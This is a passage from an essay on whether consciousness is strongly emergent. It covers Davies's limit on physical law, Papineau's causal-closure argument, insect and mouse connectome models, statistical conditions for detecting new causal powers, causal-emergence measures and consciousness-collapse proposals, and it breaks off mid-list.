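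Most systems fall far below this limit, but the number of possibilities can grow very quickly. A full description of 400 entangled particles, each with two states, needs about 2⁴⁰⁰ numbers, which is slightly more than the limit of 10¹²⁰. Davies also applies the limit to proteins, which are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid, and puts the threshold at about 60 links, close to the size of the smallest working protein. He suggests that life may begin where strong emergence does. This coincidence is weaker than it looks, because there are only 20⁶⁰, or about 10⁷⁸, possible chains with 60 links, and it takes 93 links to pass 10¹²⁰. The threshold of 60 works only if we count something more than the sequence, such as the ways the chain can fold.

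A larger problem for the argument is that nature may not need to calculate anything. A soap film settles into the shape with the least area whether or not any computer could work the shape out. Someone who sees laws this way has no reason to think they become vague when the calculations get too long. Davies acknowledges that he is exploring an alternative view of laws, and he predicts from it that a quantum computer with more than about 400 entangled components will not work as its designers expect. His proposal is therefore more specific than Goff's, and engineers can refute it by building a larger quantum computer that works as designed.

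If Davies is right, the slack would allow for new causal powers, and the perfect predictor would fail because the laws it relies on would be incomplete. But something would still have to use the slack in a way that helped animals survive. The threshold also doesn't separate conscious systems from unconscious ones. The enzymes in washing powder are proteins several times longer than 60 amino acids, so if size were enough to bring in new principles, those principles would already apply to them. Davies mentions that nervous systems might have mental principles of their own, but his limit on computation doesn't explain why those principles would appear in a brain that feels pain and not in one that has stopped feeling anything.

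## Do we already know that brains run on ordinary physics and chemistry?

Carroll's case rests mainly on experiments with a few particles at a time, so it leaves open whether something different happens in living tissue. In a 2001 chapter, *The Rise of Physicalism*, the philosopher David Papineau argued that if mental forces moved matter inside the body, scientists would have found some sign of them in over a century of detailed research on living tissue. They haven't, so he concluded that such forces probably don't exist.

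### From vital forces to ion channels

Newton's laws don't limit how many kinds of force there are, and his early followers believed in vital and mental forces as well as gravity and magnetism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) recounts. In the 1840s and 1850s the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz helped establish the conservation of energy, and he argued that vital forces conflicted with it, according to the philosopher Lydia Patton.

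Papineau thinks the conflict is less direct. A mental force could take up energy and return it later, as a spring does, without changing the total. Energy conservation instead excludes a force that operates without obeying any law, because nothing would guarantee that it returned the energy it took up. Papineau (2005), in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, therefore attributes the rejection of special forces mainly to physiology and molecular biology.

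One of his examples is the discovery of what enzymes do. Louis Pasteur had held that only living cells could ferment sugar. In 1897 the German chemist Eduard Buchner ground up yeast, pressed out the juice and found that the juice alone turned sugar into alcohol. Biochemists later worked out the chains of reactions by which cells get energy from food, and the structure of DNA explained how ordinary chemistry could pass on hereditary traits. People had once attributed fermentation, metabolism and heredity to a vital force.

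The finding closest to the mind concerns nerve cells. In 1952 the British physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a theory of how a pulse travels along the giant nerve fibre of a squid. They had held the voltage across the fibre's membrane at one value after another and measured how much sodium and potassium current flowed at each. From these measurements they built an equation:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L).

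V is the voltage across the membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is any current supplied from outside. The other terms are the currents carried by sodium, by potassium and by a small leak. Each g is the largest conductance that current can have, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The quantities m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the paths for the ions are open. Hodgkin and Huxley then calculated the speed of a pulse, which they had not used in building the equation. They calculated 18.8 metres per second and measured 21.2.

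They did not know what opened and closed the paths. Later researchers identified the proteins that do it, and in 1976 Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann recorded the current through a single ion channel. None of this work required a force that acts only inside living bodies.

Papineau told 3:16 AM that mainstream scientists still accepted vital and mental powers a century ago and gave them up only around the middle of the twentieth century. The blog post *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism* praises his chapter but notes that its history is quick and in places speculative. The argument depends much more on the experiments than on when scientists changed their minds.

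### What "physical" has to mean

The philosopher Hagen (2010), in *Physicalism, Pluralism and Causal Completeness*, objects that physiology isn't physics. Even if nerve cells and enzymes fully account for the body's movements, someone still has to show that physics accounts for the nerve cells and enzymes. Hagen cites the biologist Denis Noble, who thinks that organs and cells influence their own genes and proteins in ways that the parts alone cannot explain.

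Montero and Papineau (2005), in *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, reply to a similar objection. They admit that current physiology doesn't explain all bodily movements. They claim only that nobody has found an irreducibly mental cause, and they infer that there probably aren't any. Their conclusion is enough for the dispute with Goff, whose argument from evolution needs consciousness to have new powers. New powers found only in other organs, such as the kidney, wouldn't help his argument.

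Yates raises a more serious difficulty in *Emergence, Downwards Causation and the Completeness of Physics*. He argues that the usual statements of closure don't exclude emergent downward causation, and that a statement strong enough to exclude it needs further evidence. Goff, for example, could accept that every physical event, including Anushka's choice about the cheese, has a physical cause, yet still believe that her whole brain makes some particles move in ways the Core Theory doesn't predict. In his 2005 article, Papineau gives a version of closure that would exclude this, in which microscopic causes account for every microscopic effect. Goff denies this version, and it's harder to support by pointing out that physiologists have never found a mental force, since they might not recognise the influence of a whole brain as one.

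In *Physical Determinability*, Gibb points out that energy conservation excludes mental influence only if a mind would have to add energy to a system or redistribute the energy already there. On her view, mental events are "double preventers", which stop something that would otherwise have stopped a physical cause from working. A guard who keeps a saboteur away from a power cable helps to keep the lights on without supplying any electricity. This may answer the argument from energy, but the pain would still have to stop something in the cook's brain that would have happened without it. The perfect predictor would wrongly expect that event, so Gibb still has to explain why physiologists haven't noticed such discrepancies.

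### How likely were they to notice?

Montero and Papineau discuss when a failed search counts as evidence. We reject ghosts partly because nobody has ever found one. But if someone visits a cellar only during the day, never seeing a bat there is poor evidence that it has none. We can put this as a formula. Let d be the probability that research so far would have revealed new powers in brains if they existed. If nobody has found any, then

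new odds of such powers = old odds × (1 − d).

If d is 90%, a century of failure makes the powers ten times less likely than before. If d is 10%, it hardly matters.

Goff used to accept Papineau's argument, but he now thinks d is low. In *Putting Consciousness First* he accepts that we know a great deal about the chemistry of nerve cells and a fair amount about what large regions of the brain do. But he says we know very little about how the cells carry out those functions, so we can't tell whether ordinary electrochemistry fully accounts for them. He notes that each pixel of a functional MRI brain scan covers 5.5 million neurons, at least 22 billion synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another) and 220 kilometres of axons (the fibres that carry the signals). Drawing on a 2020 book by the biologist Matthew Cobb, he adds that scientists were only 70% of the way through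 mapping the wiring of a maggot's brain.

The scanner figure weakens Papineau's argument less than it seems to, because his evidence comes from work on single cells and molecules, and a blurry scan doesn't cast doubt on a recording from one ion channel. The maggot is a better example, but even a finished map of its brain wouldn't show whether ordinary physics and chemistry are enough. The map shows which cells connect to which, and it would look exactly the same if the cells had extra powers when they worked together. We could test for such powers by checking whether someone can work out what the brain does from the map and what physiologists know about the cells.

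Researchers have mapped brains much more fully since Goff wrote. *The connectome of an insect brain* (2023) completed the map of the maggot's brain, which has about 3,000 neurons, not the 10,000 that Goff mentions. For the adult fruit fly, Pipkin (2020), in *Mapping the mind of a fly*, reported only a partial map. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024) covers the whole brain of a female, with 50 million synapses. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, added the brain and nerve cord of a male, which have 166,691 neurons according to their 2025 preprint. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium also published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex.

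| What researchers have mapped | Year | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm nervous system | 1986 | 302 |
| Part of an adult fly's brain | 2020 | over 25,000 |
| Maggot brain | 2023 | about 3,000 |
| Female fly brain | 2024 | 139,255 |
| One cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | 2025 | about 84,000 |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,691 |

No one can yet map all 86 billion neurons in a human brain, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*. Even the mouse sample is only about 1/500 of a mouse's brain.

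### Predicting what a brain will do

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the female fly's map into a working model. They treated each neuron as a simple device that adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection, and the chemical that the first neuron releases determined whether it excited or inhibited the second. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. They also used the model to predict which other neurons would set off feeding, then used light to activate those neurons in live flies. About nine in ten of the predictions they could check were right.

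It's remarkable that such a crude model works. The fly's neurons differ in shape and ion channels, some don't fire pulses, and hormones alter how they respond, but Shiu and colleagues left all of this out. Their model neurons were also silent until stimulated, whereas real neurons are often active without stimulation. The team tested mainly feeding and grooming, so their results are weak evidence about how a fly learns or chooses between options.

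Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, also in 2024, modelled 64 types of cell in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They took the wiring from maps but didn't know the cells' electrical properties, so they adjusted those until the network could detect motion in films. Although they never fitted the network to recordings from real neurons, its activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, including which cells respond to brightening and which to darkening. But networks with identical wiring sometimes solved the task in different ways, so the wiring alone wasn't enough to work out how the real cells behave.

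The MICrONS researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's brain while the mouse watched films, then sliced up the tissue. A related team led by Eric Wang trained an artificial neural network on recordings of this kind. The network could then predict how the neurons would respond to new kinds of images, but not the part of each response that changes from one showing of a film to the next.

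These three models differ in how strong their evidence is against new causal powers. Wang's network learned from the activity of real, awake brains, so if consciousness had been moving ions in those brains, the network would have learned those effects too, and its accuracy is no evidence either way. Lappalainen's network is better evidence, because its designers chose the settings without looking at the activity they wanted to predict. The best evidence would come from models like Hodgkin and Huxley's, in which researchers measure the parts separately and then calculate what the whole will do. In 2015 the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland tried this for a piece of rat cortex containing about 31,000 neurons, using data on the ion channels and shapes of individual cells. Its simulation reproduced several patterns that experimenters had found in real tissue, but the team had to estimate most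 of the connections, and nobody had recorded from every cell in a similar piece of real cortex for comparison.

How the fly models bear on Goff's view depends on whether flies are conscious. Feinberg, for one, thinks arthropods have feelings. If he is right, and consciousness evolved because its new powers were useful, a fly's brain should have such powers, and a model without them should fail to reproduce something that matters to the fly. The models' failures so far don't point to missing powers, though nobody has modelled much of what flies do. If flies feel nothing, the models don't bear on Goff's view of conscious brains, but they show how much an animal can do without consciousness.

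### Why a gap is not a new power

Suppose a model of a brain includes every ordinary ingredient its builder knows of and still gets a fifth of the activity wrong. This error would neither support nor count against a strong emergentist's claim that consciousness accounts for that fifth, because we should expect errors of this size whether or not brains have new powers.

When a model of a nervous system fails, the cause is often a missing measurement. The roundworm has 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring map since 1986. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton stimulated its neurons one at a time and recorded how the rest responded. The signals did not spread as the map predicted. Ordinary chemistry, rather than new powers, accounts for at least some of the mismatch. When the team repeated the experiment with mutant worms that had trouble releasing certain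 signalling molecules, some of the unexpected responses vanished. Those molecules drift between cells that have no synapse connecting them, so a wiring map does not show this signalling.

A map of one animal's brain can also mislead researchers about another's. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compares two fly maps and finds that strong connections are largely stable, but their exact strengths vary surprisingly, both between flies and within a single fly. One fly had almost twice as many of the most common type of cell in the mushroom body, a region flies need for learning. If a model of the first fly mispredicts the second, this may be because their brains differ.

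Noise limits how much of a cell's response even a perfect model can predict. Synapses often fail to release their signalling chemical when a pulse arrives, and recordings contain errors. Suppose a cell's average response has a variance of 10 across pictures, and its response to any one picture also has a variance of 10 across repeated showings. A model that predicted every average exactly would explain 10/(10 + 10), or half, of the total variance.

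"Noise" might only be a name for whatever the researchers can't explain, and the mind might be at work in it, so the successes so far don't refute strong emergence. But the leftover activity would support strong emergence only if it differed from what ordinary noise would produce, and still differed after researchers had measured the cells properly.

### A nerve cell in a dish

The most accurate predictions about nerve cells come from cells removed from the brain. In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same fluctuating current into single neurons in slices of rat cortex. The neurons fired at nearly the same moments each time, usually to within a millisecond. Neurons in an awake animal respond much less consistently when the animal sees the same picture twice. The most likely explanation is that the cells are reliable but their inputs keep changing, since each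 cell receives signals from thousands of others that the experimenter isn't recording.

Goff doesn't have to accept that explanation, though, because he attributes the new powers to certain complex wholes, such as conscious brains. Even if he is right, a neuron in a dish or the squid's nerve fibre should behave exactly as chemistry predicts. The nineteenth-century vitalists Papineau discusses were easier to refute, because many of them thought vital forces were at work in yeast and muscle, where chemists could look for them.

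Physiologists have some evidence from whole, conscious people. Around 1900 the American chemist Wilbur Atwater had volunteers live for days in a sealed chamber that measured the heat they gave off. The energy that left their bodies matched the energy they got from food to within one per cent. That excludes a large supply of energy from outside physics, but not a small one. A resting person gives off about 100 watts, so an error of one per cent is one watt. Every second, one watt could give 0.1 electron volts each to about 6 × 10¹⁹ ions, or some 700 million ions for each neuron in the brain. An influence from outside physics that changed only the odds of quantum events might need no energy at all.

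In 1976 Philip Seeman and colleagues measured how strongly various antipsychotic drugs bind to receptors in brain tissue from calves. Psychiatrists prescribed smaller doses of the drugs that bound more strongly. So molecules in the brains of awake patients seem to bind much as they do in a test tube, at least on average. If consciousness changed the chemistry of every cell, relations like this would probably break down.

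The value of d therefore depends on what the new powers are like. If they acted strongly on most nerve cells most of the time, scientists would very probably have noticed, so Papineau's argument is convincing against powers of that kind. But if they acted only in a conscious brain, on a few ions at a few critical moments, nobody could have noticed, because nobody has yet recorded all the inputs to a single neuron in an awake brain and checked whether it fired as ordinary physics and chemistry predict. Such a power would still have to be strong enough to change behaviour, or selection could not have favoured it. Goff's reply leaves him with this narrower possibility. Our ignorance of how the brain works doesn't make it likely, and the case from physics against such a power is unaffected.

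### Goff's allies

Goff also points to scientists who reject reductionism. He says that the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell assumes in his work that brains are strongly emergent. He also mentions Martin Picard, whose laboratory studies mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. The laboratory models them as interacting socially instead of trying to reduce their behaviour to chemistry. Picard's approach may be useful, but a biologist can describe ants as social and still think that their movements are entirely chemical.

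In *Free Agents* (2023), Mitchell argues that organisms, including people, really do make choices. Events among molecules are partly random, he says, so the state of the particles at one moment doesn't settle what an animal will do next. Most of the molecular detail also doesn't affect a neuron's response, which depends on whether its total input crosses a threshold. Evolution and experience have set the thresholds and connections so that they reflect the animal's goals. Mitchell concludes that the way an animal is organised helps determine what it does, and that the whole animal is therefore a cause. In *Naturalising Agent Causation* (2022), he and Henry Potter list eight features of a system that can act for itself, including randomness at the lowest level, and describe such a system as entirely natural.

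Mitchell's claim is weaker than the one Goff needs. The thresholds and connections are made of particles too, and causal closure allows for chance. The perfect predictor would know how the cook's neurons are connected, and if they work as Mitchell describes, it would always get the odds of her choices right. Mitchell denies that free will requires violating the laws of physics, and he proposes no change to the Born rule. Some of what he writes about the organism settling what physics leaves open could mean that the whole organism changes the odds, which would be strong emergence. But he doesn't say which odds would differ or by how much. His account also begins with single cells that move towards food, so even if organisms had such a power, it would not be specific to consciousness.

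Lee Cronin and Sara Walker's assembly theory is about how complicated objects come to exist. They assign each object an assembly index, the smallest number of steps needed to build it from basic pieces, when one may reuse anything already made. Take the word "banana", with letters as the pieces. One can join N and A to make NA, join B and A to make BA, join those to make BANA, and add the second NA, so its index is 4. For a collection of objects they define the total assembly as

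A = Σ e^(aᵢ) (nᵢ − 1)/N_T,

where aᵢ is the index of the i-th kind of object, nᵢ is the number of copies of it, and N_T is the number of objects altogether. A single complicated molecule could be an accident, and the term nᵢ − 1 gives it no weight. Many copies of it suggest that something has kept making it. When Cronin's group tested over a hundred molecules and samples in 2021, only those from living things or their products had an index above about 15.

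The "memory" in nature that Goff mentions is this dependence on history. A cell can make a complicated molecule because it inherited the machinery for the earlier steps. In their 2023 paper in *Nature*, Cronin, Walker and colleagues write that the laws of physics don't predict the emergence of life, and Walker has said elsewhere that explaining life will take new physics. But in the same paper they write that their framework doesn't alter the existing laws and instead redefines the objects they apply to. They don't propose that any atom in the inherited machinery moves in an unusual way, and experience is not part of the theory. Someone could accept all of it and still expect the perfect predictor to be right about every particle in the cook's brain.

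## What would count as a sign of strong emergence in a brain?

Goff expects the perfect predictor to be wrong about some particles in a conscious brain, and he thinks its mistakes would help neuroscientists locate consciousness. In his Scientific American article, he supposes that the neural processes behind consciousness behave in ways that nobody could predict from chemistry and physics, even in principle. Finding such processes would then be a "giant 'HERE IT IS!' in the brain".

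Researchers could use a marker of consciousness, because they cannot observe another person's experience. They rely on outward signs, mainly what people say, and in *Putting Consciousness First* Goff doubts that any experiment can justify these signs. His example is the overflow thesis, which holds that people have experiences they cannot attend to. In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling flashed twelve letters, in three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People felt they had seen them all but could name only four or five. Yet if a tone just after the flash told them which row to name, they usually got about three of its four letters. Asking them doesn't settle whether they experienced all twelve letters and lost most of them before they could speak, or experienced only a vague array.

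### The front or the back of the brain

Neuroscientists disagree about where in the brain consciousness is, for much the same reason. Dehaene and other supporters of global workspace theory think we consciously see something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts information about it widely. Tononi and other supporters of integrated information theory place consciousness mainly at the back. Activity at the front often accompanies people's reports of what they experience, but reporting may cause that activity. If experimenters stop asking for reports, they can no longer be sure what anyone experienced. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test on 256 people that supporters of both theories had helped design, and some of each theory's predictions failed.

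Goff suggests that if some functions of the front of the brain turned out not to come from ordinary electrochemistry alone, and researchers found nothing like this at the back, this would be powerful evidence that the seat of consciousness is at the front.

Finding new powers in the front of the brain would be strong evidence only if consciousness were their source. The powers might belong to some other property of the front, while the back had experiences with ordinary effects. Researchers would have to check that the powers and consciousness come and go together, and for that they need some other sign of consciousness. They could start with clear cases, such as a person chatting and the same person under deep anaesthesia. If the powers went with consciousness every time, researchers could then look for them in unclear cases, such as Sperling's letters. Goff's marker could therefore extend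 the use of reports but could not replace them.

Showing that something can't be predicted "even in principle" is also difficult because, as the roundworm experiments showed, a prediction can fail simply by leaving out something ordinary. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny grains from pollen jittering in water and wondered whether they were alive. He then tried grains from long-dead plants, ground glass and a chip of the Sphinx, and they all jittered too. Decades later, physicists worked out that water molecules hitting the grains caused the motion.

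### Five conditions

A test that could persuade someone who doubts Goff's argument would have to meet four conditions:

1. Someone predicts what the tissue will do, from measurements of its parts and before looking at the result.
2. The tissue reliably does something else.
3. The difference appears when the person or animal is conscious and disappears when they are not.
4. No ordinary cause explains the difference.

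These would establish a new causal power linked to consciousness. Goff's claim about evolution requires a fifth:

5. Animals inherit the difference, and it helps them survive and reproduce.

The first condition rules out models, such as Wang's, that researchers have fitted to recordings from awake brains. If the tissue is one cell in the cook's brain, researchers would have to measure its ion channels, shape and synapses separately, record every input that arrives while she is awake, and calculate when the cell should fire.

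The second condition matters most when the difference is small. For almost three decades, until 2007, the engineer Robert Jahn's laboratory at Princeton University had volunteers try to influence random number generators, and reported shifts of a few parts in ten thousand. In 2000, Jahn's group and two German laboratories reported that they had repeated the main experiment together and found no significant shift. The machines were outside anyone's head, so the result doesn't bear on Goff's view, but a tiny effect reported in a brain could also fail to replicate.

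Anaesthesia is an imperfect way to meet the third condition, because some patients who look unconscious are not. In a 2017 study, anaesthetists used a cuff around one arm to keep a muscle relaxant out of the hand, then asked patients to squeeze, and 12 of 260 did. Anaesthetics can also change the tissue directly, as propofol does by making certain channels stay open longer. Patients cool by about a degree in the first hour, which slows many channels by roughly a tenth. A cell may therefore behave differently under anaesthesia for reasons unrelated to the loss of experience. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing several kinds of unconsciousness, including dreamless sleep. They could also keep the dose constant and compare moments when a volunteer responds with moments when the volunteer does not.

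An ordinary cause can also come and go with consciousness. Firing neurons produce electric fields, and Sanfey (2023), in *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality*, reviews evidence that these fields directly affect other neurons. Slow waves can cross hippocampal tissue without chemical synapses, and applied fields that imitate the brain's own can alter firing in brain slices. The effect is probably strongest when many cells fire together, and how they fire together changes between waking and anaesthesia. The errors of a model that included only synapses would therefore depend on the whole brain and vary with consciousness, so they would look very much like Goff's marker. But these fields are ordinary electromagnetism, and the perfect predictor would have included them. The molecular biologist Johnjoe McFadden identifies consciousness with information in the brain's electromagnetic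 field. If he is right, consciousness moves ions without any departure from the Core Theory.

Nobody can make a complete list of ordinary causes, so the fourth condition can only be met to a degree. In the 1920s physicists found that electrons from some radioactive atoms carried off less energy than the atoms had lost. Niels Bohr was prepared to give up the conservation of energy for such events. Wolfgang Pauli instead proposed an unseen particle, the neutrino, which experimenters detected in 1956. Anyone who found an unexplained effect in a brain would face a similar choice, and would have good reason to look for an undetected ordinary cause before giving up an established law.

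The fifth condition needs a whole population of animals. Breeders use the formula

R = h²S,

where S is how far the animals that reproduce exceed the average in some trait, h² is the share of the variation that comes from inherited differences of the right kind, and R is how far their offspring exceed the old average. Suppose a new power raises the chance of some event in the brain by a percentage point on average, the animals that reproduce have a shift 0.2 points larger, and h² is 0.3. The next generation's average shift would be 0.06 points larger.

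To show that selection favoured the power itself, researchers would also have to separate its effects from those of the ordinary traits that go with it. Any gene that affects the new power does so by changing proteins, which will also have ordinary effects. The researchers would have to show by calculation that animals with the same proteins but without the new power would leave fewer offspring.

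### How many trials it would take

Suppose that ordinary physics gives some quantum event in the brain a chance of one in two, and that consciousness raises it to 51%. In n independent trials, the proportion that comes out one way has a standard error, or typical random error, of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n) = 0.5/√n.

Physicists usually claim a discovery only when a result is at least five standard errors from what they expected without it. Random error alone would produce a result that far above the expected value about once in 3.5 million experiments. If the shift is δ, they therefore need δ = 5 × 0.5/√n, which gives

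n = (2.5/δ)².

| Shift in the chance of the event | Independent trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 625 |
| 1 percentage point | 62,500 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 6.25 million |
| 0.01 percentage points | 625 million |

Detecting a shift ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many trials. These numbers are a little low, because random error would push half of all such experiments below the detection threshold. A nine in ten chance of detecting a shift of one point requires about 99,000 trials.

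The number of readings needed is manageable for ion channels. If a channel opens and closes fast enough to give 500 independent readings a second, 62,500 readings take about two minutes and 6.25 million take three and a half hours. Recordings from cells in awake animals rarely last that long, but an experimenter could combine many of them.

The harder part is knowing the odds in advance. Physicists can calculate the odds for simple quantum events very precisely, but nobody can do this for a protein made of thousands of atoms in living tissue. Biologists instead measure how often similar channels open under known conditions, and the answer depends on the voltage across the membrane. A common formula is

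p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z(V − V₀)/26.7)),

where p is the chance that the channel is open, V is the voltage in millivolts, V₀ is the voltage at which the channel is open half the time, z is the amount of charge that moves when the channel opens, and 26.7 is the value for body temperature. If z is 4, then near V₀ the chance changes by about 3.7 percentage points for each millivolt. An error of 0.27 millivolts would look exactly like a one-point shift, and an error of 0.027 millivolts like a shift of a tenth of a point. The voltage in a neuron of an awake animal often wanders by several millivolts as inputs arrive.

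More trials don't remove this kind of error. If the electrode reads 0.3 millivolts too high whenever the animal is awake, the average of six million readings will still be wrong. Recording from thousands of channels at once doesn't help either, because channels in the same patch of membrane share the same voltage and therefore the same error.

A new power could be strong enough to matter to an animal and still be hard to detect in any one channel, because a neuron responds to the combined effect of many channels. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 channels that are each open half the time. On average 5,000 are open, and the number typically varies by 50 in either direction. If consciousness raises each channel's chance of being open by one percentage point, an extra 100 will be open on average. That is twice the usual variation, and it could easily decide whether a cell near its threshold fires.

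Meeting the fifth condition would take far more work. Measuring one animal's shift to within a tenth of a percentage point takes 250,000 independent trials, even if that margin is only one standard error. In a breeding experiment, researchers would need to do this for hundreds of animals and know the voltage in each to within a few hundredths of a millivolt.

### Measures that only compare levels of description

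Of the existing measures that might seem to detect new powers, one tracks consciousness remarkably well and comes close to meeting the third condition. Marcello Massimini's group in Milan sends a magnetic pulse into the brain and records the electrical echo. The more varied the echo, the less a computer can compress the recording. In 2016 the group reported that a single cutoff on this measure separated conscious from unconscious states in a benchmark group of 150 people. But nobody has predicted the echo from the cells alone and then recorded a different one. Ordinary nerve cells that respond together in deep sleep and separately in waking would produce the same results.

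In 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed a measure of "causal emergence" that compares the effective information in a detailed description of a system with that in a coarser one. Effective information is how much the system's next state would reveal about its previous state if the system were put into each of its states equally often.

Take a device with four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C it jumps at random to A, B or C, and from D it stays at D. If the next state is D, we know that the device started at D. Picking out one of four possibilities is worth 2 bits. If the next state is A, B or C, we know only that the device did not start at D, which is worth log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. The average is

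¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.42 ≈ 0.81 bits.

A coarser description of the device uses a single state X for A, B and C. X always leads to X, and D always leads to D. If we start the device in X and D equally often, we can always tell from the next state which one we chose, so the effective information is 1 bit. By this measure, the coarse description has more causal power than the detailed one.

The device still follows its rules, and we worked out the coarse description from the detailed one, as the perfect predictor could. Part of the gain comes from a change in the starting states. The detailed calculation started the device in D a quarter of the time, while the coarse one started it there half the time. If we start it in D half the time in both, the detailed description also gives exactly 1 bit. Effective information may be a good guide to which description is most useful to a scientist, but a high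 score for a brain would not be evidence that any ion had moved unexpectedly.

Fernando Rosas, Pedro Mediano and colleagues proposed another measure in 2020. They count a feature of the whole as causally emergent if it predicts the future in a way that no single part does. Their practical test uses the quantity

Ψ = I(Vₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼₜ ; Vₜ₊₁).

V is the feature of the whole, each Xⱼ is one of the parts, and I(a ; b) is the information that a gives about b. A positive Ψ is enough for causal emergence under this definition. Suppose two cells switch on and off at random, except that a connection between them keeps the number of active cells odd if it was odd and even if it was even. If we know whether the number is odd now, we can predict with certainty whether it will be odd next, which is 1 bit of information. Knowing the state of only one cell doesn't help with that prediction, so Ψ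 is 1. But anyone who knew the state of both cells and how they were connected could predict the result just as well.

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues tested their measure on the Game of Life, and the moving patterns on the grid met its criterion for emergence. The measure was not designed to distinguish strong emergence from weak, and this result shows that it cannot, since those patterns are only weakly emergent.

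According to Sanfey, some people who work on causal emergence claim that new causal properties really appear at certain levels of complexity, while others treat the higher-level causes purely as a matter of what we can know. Sanfey argues that a large structure can't have more causal power than its microscopic parts without some new physical law. The four-state device supports this argument, since its score rises with no change in what it does.

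Integrated information theory has the same limitation. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its causal power as a whole exceeds that of its parts, and Φ measures the excess. Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *The case for neurons*, point out that the theory's mathematics takes a physical description of a system as input and gives a description of its experience as output. The calculation doesn't change how the system physically evolves, so a brain could have a very high Φ and still obey the Core Theory.

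### If consciousness collapses quantum states

Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, develop a proposal that departs from ordinary quantum physics. A particle can be in a superposition, with no single position but an amplitude for each of several. Erwin Schrödinger's equation, which describes how quantum states change, never ends a superposition. Textbooks therefore add that a measurement makes the state collapse to a single outcome, but they don't specify what counts as a measurement. In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner suggested that consciousness causes the collapse. Chalmers and McQueen don't endorse this idea and have considerable sympathy for rival interpretations, but they think it deserves a precise theory.

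In the simplest version of the theory that consciousness collapses quantum superpositions, conscious states can never be in superposition. This version fails because of the quantum Zeno effect, in which frequent measurement keeps a system from changing. The chance that a system has left its starting state after a short time t is roughly (t/τ)², where τ depends on the system. If collapses happen n times during a period T, the total chance of leaving is about n × (T/(nτ))², or T²/(nτ²), which approaches zero as n grows. If every slight mixture of conscious and unconscious states collapsed at once, an unconscious brain would never wake up, and no animal could have become conscious.

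Chalmers and McQueen therefore prefer a version in which superpositions of conscious states are possible but unstable. They use integrated information to describe how different two conscious states are, and a theory by the physicist Philip Pearle to describe how a superposition collapses gradually. Collapses must be quick enough for people to have definite experiences, but not so quick that nothing changes. They also can't be too frequent, because each tends to produce a little heat. Physicists have proposed looking for heat from other kinds of collapse in a German cave that stays at 9°C all year. Such heat would be much harder to detect in a living brain.

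This proposal meets the first condition unusually well, because quantum theory predicts interference from an undisturbed superposition, and collapse would destroy it. According to integrated information theory, even some very simple systems are slightly conscious, so researchers could use a quantum computer to test the version of the proposal based on that theory. They would put two units into a superposition of being connected and disconnected. If the usual interference appeared, quick collapse and standard integrated information theory could not both be right. In 2016 a group built a quantum gate that put swapping two bits and leaving them alone into superposition. But the gate's units did not feed back into each other, so according to the theory it has no consciousness, and the result doesn't count against the proposal.

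Experimenters have also put molecules of 2,000 atoms into superpositions of position. Chalmers and McQueen conclude that quick collapse fits badly with panpsychism. If an electron's charge or position were a form of consciousness whose superpositions collapsed quickly, physicists would not see the interference they see every day. Goff could combine his panpsychism with this proposal only if simple experiences did not collapse superpositions, or collapsed them very slowly.

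The decisive experiment would put an isolated human being into a superposition of two conscious states and look for interference. Chalmers and McQueen call this far-fetched, and most methods for isolating a system require temperatures at which living tissue stops working. A detailed simulation of a human brain on a quantum computer might be more feasible, but if it showed interference, biological features missing from the simulation could still cause collapse in real brains.

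Even a successful experiment would leave open whether consciousness caused the collapse. If conscious states always go with certain physical states, no experiment can show which of the two triggers it. A physicalist could say that a new law of physics applies to brains organised in a certain way. Such a law would count as strong emergence in the sense that matters for the perfect predictor, but it would not show that experience was anything beyond the physical state.

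A bigger problem for the evolutionary argument is that, under the Born rule, consciousness would affect when a state collapses but not how. Chalmers and McQueen accept that this makes it something like a roll of the dice. Intelligent behaviour would be no more likely than if an unconscious property caused the collapse, so selection could not favour conscious animals over animals with that property. Chalmers and McQueen reply that consciousness would be the actual cause of collapse and might explain why people do anything definite at all. But consciousness could cause behaviour in this way without being useful to the animal.

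Chalmers and McQueen also describe a stronger version, in which experiences of acting bias the outcomes towards more intelligent choices, while perception still follows the Born rule. This is the kind of modified rule that Carroll wrote down, and it could in principle meet all five conditions. They do not find it especially attractive, because it gives up the simplicity of quantum theory. It also doesn't specify the size of the bias, so an experimenter who found no effect after six million trials would not know whether to stop.

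### Running a brain backwards

Another proposal doesn't depend on any particular theory of consciousness. *On the causal efficacy of qualia* (2025) sets out a test for whether anything beyond ordinary physics could have influenced what a system did. Apart from collapse, the laws of particles can run in either direction, so the test goes like this for the cook:

1. Take the exact state of her body just after she has said "that hurts".
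2. Use the ordinary laws to calculate backwards to an earlier state that would have led there.
3. Change some microscopic details of that earlier state, such as the exact positions of a few atoms.
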